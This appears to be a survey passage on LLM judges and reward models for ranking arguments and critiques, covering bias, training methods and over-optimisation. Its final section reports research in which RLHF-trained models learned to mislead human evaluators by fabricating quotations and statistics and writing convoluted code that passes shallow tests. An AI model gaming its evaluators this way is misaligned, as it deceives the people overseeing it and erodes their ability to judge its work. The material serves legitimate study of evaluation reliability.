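Correlations are much higher in studies that rank a few systems instead of many arguments. *A LLM-Based Ranking Method for the Evaluation of Automatic Counter-Narrative Generation* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2024) ranked nine sources of short replies to hate speech: four models, each in a prompted and a fine-tuned version, and human writers. The judge was JudgeLM, a model already fine-tuned for comparing texts. It compared every pair of replies to each hateful message. The source of the better reply got one point, or each source got half a point if the replies tied.

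Three people judged a sample of 720 comparisons. Zubiaga and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.88 between these judges' ranking of the nine sources and JudgeLM's, compared with at most 0.50 for older metrics based on similarity to a reference text. The 0.88 appears too high. The study lists the human writers third in the ranking by the larger version of JudgeLM, but their printed score of 8.98 would put them sixth. Ranking them sixth lowers the correlation to 0.70. The mistake is probably in the rank, because the printed scores add up to 100 and reproduce the reported Pearson correlation of 0.73.

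Even if the figure of 0.88 is correct, it is weak evidence of how well a judge assesses single arguments. Each source took part in 160 of the 720 comparisons, so a judge could misjudge many individual replies and still rank the sources well.

The same caution applies to the three models that Yeginbergen and colleagues tested in 2025 as judges of counter-arguments. The models rated 75 counter-arguments from 1 to 3 on opposition, relatedness, specificity, factuality and persuasiveness, using the same instructions as the human raters. The total scores were used to rank the five counter-arguments to each argument, one written by a person and four by models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rankings correlated most strongly with the human raters', at 0.82.

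All three models, like the human raters, ranked the human-written counters last overall. If two judges agree on which of five texts is worst and order the other four at random, their rank correlation averages 0.5. Some of the 0.82 correlation may therefore come from a single easy distinction. The test also left out philosophical topics.

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses and uses a tournament to decide which ones to develop. Each new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1,200. The system compares the leading hypotheses in simulated debates over several turns and the others in a single turn. Elo ratings suit this system because new hypotheses keep arriving and it has to choose between them before all the comparisons are finished.

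To check the ratings, Gottweis and colleagues used difficult science questions with known answers. Answers with higher Elo ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. This check is not possible for critiques of an ethical theory. A rising Elo rating would show only that the model rated newer critiques above older ones, and the same model may have written both.

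### Biases, and what reduces them

Order bias has the best remedy. In Ocampo and colleagues' study, Mistral-22B and Olmo2-7B tended to pick the argument labelled "B" whatever it said. Mistral-22B still matched the human verdict in about 43% of pairs, because "B" was often the right answer, but its ranking had a correlation slightly below zero with the human one. Stronger models have the problem too. A 2026 newsletter by Doroshenko lists the results of 27 models on a benchmark of position bias, and the best of them reversed its verdict in 19.8% of cases when the two texts changed places. (Such rates depend on how close the texts are in quality, so the figure for critiques could be quite different.)

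Presenting each pair in both orders cancels a constant preference for one position but doubles the number of prompts. Gienapp and colleagues' design for a hundred critiques has 700 comparisons, which would take 1,400 prompts. If 20% of verdicts reversed with the order, about 140 comparisons would end as ties. Repeating a prompt in the same order helps little, because majority voting can only correct errors that vary between runs. Ocampo and colleagues found that at most 7.75% of a model's verdicts varied over three runs, but even the best model disagreed with the human annotators on 47% of pairs.

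Length is harder to deal with. From cases where JudgeLM and the human judges disagreed, Zubiaga and colleagues concluded that JudgeLM preferred longer, more detailed replies. It also favoured replies that cited research, whether or not the research existed. For general chatbots, a statistical correction for length works well. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimated how much of a model's advantage came from length and removed that part, which raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. The same method could easily overcorrect on critiques, since a critique is often longer because it spells out a step that a shorter one skips.

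Style also affects how judge models rank arguments. JudgeLM ranked one of the Llama systems much higher than people did, and Zubiaga and colleagues suspect this was because the system's replies opened by refusing to endorse hate speech. One such reply contained an apology and a refusal to do the task, but no argument. JudgeLM was trained on verdicts from OpenAI's models, which often open their replies in the same way.

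A related bias is a model's preference for its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models rated their own summaries higher than other texts that people considered equally good. The better a model was at recognising its own text, the stronger the preference. If one model writes the whole pool, the bias hardly affects the ranking, because every critique benefits. In a mixed pool, the judge should be a model that wrote none of the critiques, though JudgeLM's example suggests that training can pass a preference from one model to another.

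*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu et al., 2025) found that a model's pairwise verdicts can also form cycles, and that a ranking of chatbots depended on which chatbot served as the common opponent. Comparing every chatbot with every other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model raised the Kendall correlation with human votes from 0.82 to 0.86. A judge that rates critiques one at a time avoids cycles, because numerical scores can always be ordered.

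Using a panel of several models would reduce the remaining bias only if the models make different mistakes, and Ocampo and colleagues' results raise doubts about that. Without examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with Llama-70B's best ranking but only 0.32 with the human one. For Mistral-7B, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.23. Noise in the crowdworkers' verdicts explains some of the difference, because it lowers every correlation with the human ranking. But models trained on similar text may also favour the same kinds of argument, and a vote among them would make that shared preference look like independent agreement.

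## Reward models trained on expert judgements

Rewording the instructions does little to reduce a prompted judge's bias toward long or confident critiques. Developers can instead train a model on many expert verdicts, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until its own verdicts match the experts'. This takes expert time at the start, but the resulting reward model can then score any number of critiques at little expense.

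### Learning from one comparison

The commonest kind of reward model starts as an ordinary language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the reward. The model reads a position and a critique and returns, say, 1.2. Training gives these numbers a meaning through the Bradley-Terry model, with the reward *r* as the logarithm of a critique's strength:

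> P(A beats B) = σ(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the expert preferred A, the loss for the pair is

> loss = −ln σ(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)

The less probable the model made the expert's verdict, the higher the loss.

Suppose a new reward model gives 1.2 to Critique 1 of Aunt Dahlia's argument and 0.4 to Critique 3. The experts preferred Critique 3, so the model's probability for their verdict is σ(0.4 − 1.2) = σ(−0.8) = 0.31, and the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17. Training changes the weights slightly to reduce this loss, which raises the reward for Critique 3 and lowers the one for Critique 1. Once Critique 3 has a reward of 1.5 and Critique 1 has −0.5, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The pair now has much less influence on training, so further changes come mostly from pairs that the model still gets wrong.

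When researchers fit a Bradley-Terry model to a table of comparison results, they estimate a separate strength for each critique that has been compared, and only for those. A reward model computes the strength from the text, so it can score critiques that no expert has seen. But training teaches it to use any feature of the text that predicts the experts' preferences, whether that is sound reasoning or mere length.

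If experts only compare critiques of the same position, a reward of 1.5 may not indicate the same quality for critiques of two different positions, because the loss depends only on differences between rewards. The loss also doesn't depend on how strongly experts prefer one critique to another, so a pair they rated 1.00 and 0.00 counts as much as a pair they rated 0.45 and 0.43.

### Scalar and generative reward models

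A *scalar* reward model outputs a number. A *generative* reward model is still a normal language model, which reads two critiques in one prompt and writes "A" or "B", sometimes after reasoning about them.

The two kinds are mathematically close, as Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, point out. Before a language model picks a word, it computes a raw score for each option. If the scores for the two letters are *Z*ₐ and *Z*ᵦ, the probability of "A" is σ(*Z*ₐ − *Z*ᵦ), so training the model to write the expert's choice minimises the same loss as before. *GRAM* adds *label smoothing*, which aims for a probability of 0.9 on the expert's choice instead of 1. When the expert chose A, the loss becomes

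> −ln σ(*Z*ₐ − *Z*ᵦ) + 0.1 × (*Z*ₐ − *Z*ᵦ)

The loss is lowest when the scores differ by about 2.2, so training does not reward greater certainty than that. This limit seems right for verdicts on philosophical critiques, which are noisy.

In practice, the two kinds differ in how they handle unfamiliar material. In a preliminary experiment, Wang, Gan and colleagues trained both kinds on the same general preference data. The scalar model was better at predicting further verdicts from the same source, but the generative model was better on a separate benchmark. The benchmark result is probably more relevant to critiques, since a new essay may be unlike anything the experts have rated.

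They also used unlabelled text, first training their model to write pairs of responses with no information about which was better, then training it on preferences. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this method combined with label smoothing raised average accuracy on the benchmark by 11.0 points over a plain scalar model and 5.1 over a plain generative one. The approach might suit critiques well, because unlabelled critiques are easy to produce while expert ratings are scarce, but nobody seems to have tried it on them.

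A generative model can learn to reason before giving a verdict without examples of reasoning written by experts. *J1* (2026) describes training judges by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely. It converts every judging task into a form with a checkable verdict, and reports that the resulting 32-billion-parameter judge outperformed OpenAI's o3.

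### Turning a ranking into a reward

Developers can use reinforcement learning on the generator too. A common method has it write several responses to the same prompt and computes for each

> advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely, and the others less likely. The formula needs a number for every response, but a generative reward model only indicates which of two responses is better.

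The usual workaround is to compare each response with a reference response and use the probability of the letter "A" as the reward. This works badly if the judge reasons first. By the end of its reasoning it has usually settled on a winner, so the probability is near 0 or 1, and a narrow win looks just like a crushing one. In August 2026 the group behind *GRAM* proposed counting wins instead. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, describe two ways of doing so:

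- **Self-competitive ranking:** The judge compares the responses with one another, and each response's reward is its number of wins.
- **Anchor-guided ranking:** The judge compares each response with a fixed set of reference responses, called anchors, and the reward is the number of anchors it beats.

Suppose a generator writes four critiques, and the judge's verdicts put them in a clear order. Their rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The average is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.12, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

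If the verdicts form a cycle, *RRC* uses repeated votes to break it. Say A beats B by 7 votes to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. The order A, B, C contradicts 8 of the 24 votes, fewer than any other order, so the method adopts it and discards the weakest verdict, that C beats A.

The table shows how an 8-billion-parameter Llama model performed on two chatbot benchmarks after training with different rewards. All the reward models also had 8 billion parameters.

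| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 6.4 |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 |
| Generative, probability of "A" | 35.8 | 7.8 |
| Generative, wins against each other | 38.7 | 9.0 |
| Generative, anchors beaten | 39.4 | 11.0 |
| Generative, anchors beaten, eight votes per comparison | 41.3 | 11.2 |

Counting wins clearly helped on these benchmarks, but the benchmarks consist of general requests, not arguments, and language models score the responses. *RRC*'s explanation, that win counts reflect how much better one response is than another, is only partly convincing. In self-competitive ranking, any four critiques in a clear order get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, whether the best is brilliant or only slightly less bad than the rest. Anchors can show the size of the gap, since a brilliant critique might beat all eight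 anchors and the other three none. However, they don't necessarily reduce the number of comparisons. Comparing 16 responses with 8 anchors takes 128 comparisons, and comparing all 16 with one another takes 120.

### Arg-Judge: learning from what annotators picked

Arg-Judge, the filter that chose among Arg-LlaMA's one-sentence counter-arguments in 2023, was an early attempt to learn a judge of counter-arguments from people's choices. Lin and colleagues had annotators read replies from r/changemyview and pick the sentences that countered the original claim. They used these picks to build sets of four candidates with ranks from 1 (best) to 4:

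1. a sentence that annotators had picked,
2. another sentence from the same conversation,
3. a stock reply from a prepared list,
4. a sentence from an unrelated conversation.

They then trained BERT on 20,000 such sets to predict each candidate's rank. This is classification into four levels, so it does not use the Bradley-Terry loss.

On 800 new sets, Arg-Judge ranked the annotators' pick first 62% of the time, compared with 53% for ChatGPT and 38% for BERT without this training. Lin and colleagues also tested it on 500 pairs of ChatGPT-written counter-arguments, after people had chosen the better one in each pair. Arg-Judge agreed with the human choices on 79% of the pairs and ChatGPT on 77%, a difference that could easily be chance.

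The phrase "human preference data" overstates how much human judgement the training data contain. Annotators decided only whether a sentence was a counter-argument, not how good it was, and this separates rank 1 from rank 2. Ranks 3 and 4 come from how the researchers assembled the sets. A model can do well on this task by spotting stock phrases and changes of subject, but neither would help it tell Critique 1 of Aunt Dahlia's argument from Critique 3.

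### CriticGPT: planting the faults

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a much more ambitious system that OpenAI built a year later. CriticGPT is a model from the GPT-4 family that criticises computer code. It reads a question and ChatGPT's answer, quotes passages from the answer and comments on what is wrong with each.

To train a reward model for critiques, OpenAI needed people to say which critiques were better, but they often could not tell. A critique might make an obscure claim that a contractor could not check, or miss a serious bug that the contractor had missed too. So the contractors planted the bugs themselves. The procedure had five steps:

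1. A contractor edited ChatGPT's code to insert a subtle bug and described it as if in a code review. The contractor also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule.
2. The same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description. Using scales from 1 to 7, the contractor rated whether each critique caught the planted bug, missed other serious problems, contained a nitpick or reported a fake problem, and how good it was overall relative to the others.
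3. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning with this reward model turned a language model into a critic.
5. When the finished critic wrote a critique, a search used the reward model again to choose among many versions.

The search first forces the critic to quote a passage of the code, and samples four continuations. It keeps the two with the highest reward, makes each go on to quote and criticise another passage, and samples four continuations of each. After two more rounds like this there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. The search picks the one with the highest value of

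> reward + λ × number of quoted passages

where λ is a number that OpenAI can set. Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward of 1.0 and one with five comments has 0.4. With λ at 0.1, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With λ at 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6.

This setting matters because longer critiques catch more real bugs but also invent more. McAleese and colleagues found that the models that invented problems most often were also more likely to find the planted ones. Reinforcement learning alone made the critic cautious. On bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's output, it made fewer false claims than ChatGPT but could also miss more bugs. The search recovered much of the coverage while moderately increasing false claims. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's output covered as much as the model and made fewer false claims. McAleese and colleagues do not know which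 balance is best. For readers of philosophical critiques, it presumably depends on how long it takes to dismiss a bad objection.

On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of paid reviewers 63% of the time. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and took about fifty minutes per critique, though McAleese and colleagues believe that better reviewers surely exist. On hard competition problems, however, critiques from an early version did not significantly help contractors choose the correct program from a pair.

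OpenAI also used the reward model to decide which answers people should check. CriticGPT criticised mostly non-code answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, other contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Starting with the highest-reward critiques made them more likely to find a real problem.

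The planted bugs seem to have been essential. Without a known bug to refer to, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests. Something similar might work for philosophical arguments. The argument about promises to the dead becomes valid with one more premise, that nobody can wrong people without harming them. Someone could remove that premise from the complete argument and check which critiques find the gap. However, a judge might learn to look only for the kinds of fault that people plant. CriticGPT learned to omit several types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

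### A judge trained on LMCA

LMCA's critiques have experts' ratings but no planted faults. In 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reported what Qwen 3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters and publicly available weights, can learn from a few hundred of these ratings.

The researchers had the model rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, with no reasoning. Before a language model outputs a digit, it assigns a probability to each one, and the rating is the average of the digits weighted by those probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.25 for 6, 0.5 for 7 and 0.25 for 8, the rating is 7.0. The same critique always gets the same rating, and each rating takes a single step. The usual method, which lets a model reason several times and averages the results, is slow and still leaves some noise. It also makes training awkward, since there are few written expert reasons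 to imitate.

Before training, Qwen did only slightly worse without reasoning. In a small test, its weighted pairwise ranking error was 0.0997 with reasoning and 0.1082 without it. The error for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rose more, from 0.0501 to 0.0651, although its figure without reasoning is an approximation from eight sampled answers.

The researchers then trained the model to match a bell curve (a Gaussian) over the ten digits, centred on the expert's rating. If the rating corresponds to 7 and the curve has a standard deviation of one digit (assumed here for illustration), the target gives 7 about 40%, 6 and 8 about 24% each, and 5 and 9 about 5% each. A model whose curve is centred on 6 has an extra loss of about 0.5, while one centred on 2 has an extra loss of about 12. Small misses therefore add little loss, which is sensible when the expert might have said 6 on another day. Training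 only the average would be simpler, but a model could then match a mid-scale rating by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9.

The critiques were split into training and test sets in five different ways, and the model was trained on each split for three epochs, or passes through the training set. Training adjusted only a small set of added weights. On all five test sets, the trained model had a lower ranking error than the original model. Training closed about half the gap between the original model and Opus 4.8, and the trained model often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both Claude models reasoned three times about every critique.

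Three epochs of training were too few. On the fourth split, the researchers also trained a model for twelve epochs, using 262 critiques instead of 343 so they could hold some back for validation. The table shows the ranking errors on that split's test critiques, in the original English and in Mandarin translation.

| Training | English | Mandarin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| 3 epochs | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
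| 12 epochs | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

Longer training thus cut the English error by more than half and raised the model's fit to its training ratings from 0.20 to 0.98, presumably on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model did better on new examples, although a fit that close usually means a model has memorised its training examples, including their noise, and will do worse on new ones. This result comes from one split, and the others might turn out differently.

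The researchers suggest that the model could already tell many good critiques from bad ones, and that training got it to use that ability when rating. This is the more likely explanation, since a few hundred ratings are probably not enough to teach a model philosophy.

### What the judge learned

Most of the improvement came from bad critiques. One test set contained 100 that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

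| Author | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before | Scored 0.9 or more after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The original model was thus about three times as likely to give a top score to a worthless critique if another model had written it. It may have mistaken fluent, confident prose for quality. The selection of critiques may also have contributed. Cooper and colleagues deliberately included some that their best judges had overrated, so the model-written critiques were partly selected because they fool models.

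The fall to 0% proves little by itself, since a judge that had learned to give every critique a lower score would show it too. The lower ranking errors are better evidence because they depend only on order. But even if a judge had only learned to recognise a model's style and mark it down, its ranking could improve, because model-written critiques in LMCA are mostly weak.

To test whether the judge had only memorised phrases that happened to occur in good or bad critiques, the researchers had it rate reworded versions. Its ratings hardly changed and it still did better than the original model, so memorised phrases can't explain the improvement. Results were less clear for Mandarin translations, which remove the English wording altogether. After three epochs of training, the judge did worse than the original model on two of the five splits. The twelve-epoch result suggests that this was partly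 because training stopped too early.

Neither test rules out cues that survive rewording and translation. Translating a critique into Mandarin doesn't change whether it lists four vague worries or works through a single example in detail. If models tend to write the first kind and Cooper's team the second, a judge could rely on that pattern without following the reasoning in either. Length also survives, at least roughly. Measuring the ranking error only among critiques by models would be a better test, because knowing the author would then be no help. The judge may have learned more than authorship, since the top scores of the human-written critiques in the table also disappeared, but there are only about four of those critiques.

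The researchers see the judge as a step towards a reward model for training generators. They expect generators to find ways to exploit its weaknesses.

### IntelliReward: judging reviewers' questions

Reviewers often critique research papers by asking questions. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model called IntelliReward to predict how experts would judge such questions. Annotators read papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and judged 572 questions, written by human reviewers and three language models, on three yes-or-no criteria. A question meets the *effort* criterion if answering it takes real thought, *evidence* if it cites specific content from the paper, and *grounding* if it is not so generic that it could be asked of almost any other paper.

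The reward model is built on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with its weights kept fixed. Training changes only three small networks, one for each criterion, that take the model's internal activity as input. This takes under half an hour on one graphics card. Training the whole model as well raised accuracy by only one point, which fits the idea that gpt-oss-20b already has much of the relevant ability.

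Sharma and colleagues report an average accuracy of 72% for IntelliReward, compared with 53% for GPT-5 with only a prompt. This improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the right answer was usually no. In their human evaluation, the answer was yes for 52% of questions by reviewers, but for only 27%, 20% and 2% of those by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-32B, respectively. If the test questions came equally from four such sources, always predicting no would have been right about 75% of the time. GPT-4.1's accuracy of 32%, well below a coin toss, suggests that it predicted yes far too often. IntelliReward may have learned mainly how strict the experts were, which would still help to correct scores but not to rank questions.

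Using IntelliReward to train a question generator had mixed results. Human judges gave the generator's questions an average score of 0.66 out of 3, compared with 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.80 for o3 and 1.57 for reviewers' own questions. Sharma and colleagues had earlier trained a smaller model to imitate reviewers' questions directly, but it copied the tone of the questions and not their depth.

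### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Accuracy can't show whether a judge has good reasons for its verdicts. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (February 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues measured this with a dataset in which people had explained why they preferred one chatbot answer to another. They split each explanation into separate reasons and asked models for a verdict and the reasons for it. Their measure, *rationale consistency*, is the share of the human reasons that the model's reasons match, where each model reason can match only one human reason.

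In one example, a user wants short adverts for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. People preferred answer B, chiefly because answer A never names the product and exceeds the limit. OpenAI's o3 also chose B and gave three of the four human reasons. The smaller o3-mini chose B too, but gave none of them. It favoured B for its emoji and a heading claiming fewer than 100 characters, and did not check the length of either answer. Across the dataset, the two models were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4.

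Training a Qwen model on verdicts alone worsened the reasons it gave for them. Its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Checking the details takes effort and seldom changes the verdict, so this kind of training does little to encourage it.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* addresses this problem by multiplying two rewards. One is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. The other is higher when the model matches more of the reasons people gave and lists the matches earlier. If people gave four reasons and the model's first and third reasons match two of them, the precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the reward for reasons is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. The model gets 0.42 if its verdict is also right and 0 if it is wrong. With this combined reward,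 rationale consistency rose to 0.37, and accuracy on JudgeBench, a difficult test for judges, was 82.0%, compared with 75.7% after training on verdicts alone. When the model was rewarded only for its reasons, it gave verdicts that contradicted them.

The measure gives a model no credit for a good reason that people overlooked, and the reasons a model writes may not be what produced its verdict. It can't be applied to a scalar reward model or to the judge trained on LMCA, since neither gives reasons. LMCA also has few written reasons to compare with. The researchers who trained the LMCA judge thought it too demanding for experts to write out full reasoning for every critique, but a short list might be enough, and a single item would do for Critique 1 of Aunt Dahlia's argument.

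## What happens when arguments are optimised for a judge's score

A judge that relies on superficial features, such as length or a confident tone, can still rank an ordinary pool of critiques well because those features often correlate with quality. That correlation may disappear once someone uses the scores to pick from a very large pool or to train a generator. *Over-optimisation* means raising the judge's score so far that the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse.

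Part of the problem is that even a judge that rarely prefers a weak critique to a strong one can give most of its top marks to weak critiques if strong ones are rare. Suppose a judge gives top marks to 90% of strong critiques and 2% of weak ones. If it rates one of each, it puts the weak one ahead only once in 500 times. But if a generator writes a thousand critiques and only ten are strong, top marks go to nine strong critiques and about twenty weak ones, so about two thirds of the top-rated critiques are weak. Training can make this worse by raising the share of critiques that fool the judge.

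### Picking the best of many

*Best-of-n selection* means generating *n* candidates and keeping the one the judge scores highest. To see what this gains, assume that quality and score both follow normal distributions, and measure each in standard deviations from the pool's average. Assume also that they have a correlation of 0.7. (This is plausible for a good judge, since Claude Opus 5's ratings have a correlation of at least 0.56 with LMCA's noisy expert ratings.) The expected quality of a critique with score *s* is then

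> E(quality | score = *s*) = 0.7 × *s*

The highest of ten scores averages 1.54, so the winner's expected quality is 0.7 × 1.54, or 1.08. With a hundred candidates, the winner's expected quality is 1.76, which is better than about 96% of the pool. Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds 0.68, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds another 0.51 but takes ten times the work.

A perfect judge would do better, because the winner's quality would equal its score. The imperfect judge's raw score can be modelled as quality plus an independent error. At a correlation of 0.7, the error has a variance of 1.04, slightly more than quality's variance of 1. The winner of a hundred candidates has a raw score of about 3.6, and a little over half of that is error. Its quality is therefore much lower than its score, but it is still a good critique, and more candidates always help.

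Rare large errors in the judge's scores change this. Suppose one critique in a hundred has a feature that always earns the highest possible score, such as a citation of an invented theorem, and that these critiques are of average quality. If the pool contains one, it wins. The probability that a pool of n critiques contains none is 0.99ⁿ, so the winner's expected quality is its quality under normal errors multiplied by 0.99ⁿ.

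| Candidates | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's quality, normal errors | Winner's quality, 1 in 100 fools the judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.97 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 1.38 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 0.00 |

The gain peaks at around 25 candidates and is gone by 1,000. If the critiques with invented theorems are worse than average, choosing from 1,000 is worse than picking one at random.

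An ordinary test of the judge would hardly reveal this weakness. With a correlation of 0.7, the judge orders 74.7% of random pairs correctly. Only about 2% of pairs include a critique with an invented theorem, and the judge gets half of those right by chance, so its overall accuracy falls only slightly, to 74.2%.

### How quality rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of over-optimisation. Having people judge enough outputs would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, called *gold* scores, as the true quality. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, called *proxies*, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a generator's answers to general requests against a proxy and tracked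 the gold score.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* (KL) between the optimised generator and the original. For each text the optimised generator writes, take the logarithm of how many times likelier that text is than under the original generator. KL is the average of these logarithms. For best-of-n selection it depends only on *n*:

> KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

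This gives 1.4 for 10 candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. With *d* as the square root of KL, these curves fitted the gold score:

> Best-of-n: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
>
> Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

*R* is the gain in gold score over the original generator. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation then reduces it. Both constants depend on the method and the proxy.

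The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, or about 148 candidates, where the gain is 1. The gain falls to 0.95 at 1,000 candidates and 0.66 at 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose this form of curve using data up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

The curve for reinforcement learning peaks where ln *d* = α/β − 1. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n selection, both to improve quality and to over-optimise, so the same KL doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods. The curve can't be right near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

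Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Today's judges start from much more capable models and may need less data, as Qwen's improvement from a few hundred LMCA ratings suggests.

If a proxy's errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score, as in the first calculation above. The falling curves therefore mean that the proxies made other kinds of errors. Gao and colleagues mainly blame outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy rewards length even where it no longer helps. The same could happen to a judge that has seen long critiques only from careful experts.

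The generators were from the GPT-3 family, and the researchers considered them too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warned that their curves might not hold for models that can do so.

### Confirmations and revisions

A generator can also learn from preferences directly, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found over-optimisation with this method too.

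The 2022 work left open how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove an upper limit for a simplified case in which the quality of possible responses is normal and independent:

> gain ≤ σ√(2 × min[*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)])

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, *K* is the permitted KL divergence and *M* is the number of comparisons. The fraction of all possible responses that would be relevant to a given prompt is *p*, so it reflects how much comparisons made for one prompt help with another.

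With 2,000 comparisons and *p* = 0.01, the second term in the minimum is ln 41, or 3.7, so the gain cannot exceed 2.7σ. A KL of 3.7 corresponds to about 110 candidates, and using more cannot raise the limit. With 20,000 comparisons, the limit is 3.5σ, which corresponds to about 1,100 candidates. Ten times as many expert comparisons therefore justify about ten times as many candidates, but raise the limit by only 27%.

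Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 responses. The best gold score rose roughly with the square root of ln *M*. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, a curve based on plain ln *M* explained 99.0%, and one based on √*M* explained 80.3%. The first two results are too close to tell which curve is right for that proxy, but for the larger proxies with noiseless preferences, the square root of ln *M* fitted significantly better.

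The formula gives a ceiling but doesn't explain why quality falls after the peak, so it revises the 2022 account less than it may seem to. The proof that the ceiling is achievable uses a proxy that makes the best possible estimate from the comparisons, and optimising such a proxy further never lowers quality. The experiments also didn't use human preferences or involve training a generator.

### People as the target

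Human judges also have weaknesses that a generator can learn to exploit. The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a generator against a reward model that imitates people's judgements.

In one task, a model read a question about a long story, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Its reward came from another model, trained either on people's verdicts about such arguments or on general votes in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the other task, a model wrote a program and got a reward if the program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

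After training, 35 freelancers judged the answers and 10 students judged the programs, without knowing which model had produced them. They had three minutes per answer and ten per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows the results before and after training.

| | Stories, general reward | Stories, task-specific reward | Programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
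| Wrong verdicts | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Incorrect outputs approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly increased how often the models' outputs were correct. The judges spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as before, so they hadn't become lazier.

The trained models' mistakes were harder to see. When one model argued for a wrong answer about open-access publishing, it made up quotations full of statistics, and a judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Incorrect programs became more tangled, so the students relied on their own tests instead of reading the code. One such program passed all of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to find.

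In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question whether this was normal training. They found that the code cut each story off after 482 tokens (roughly, word fragments), although the stories average about 5,000. In 86% to 89% of cases, according to GPT-4o, the text left for the generator was not enough to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it couldn't check whether the generator's answer was right.

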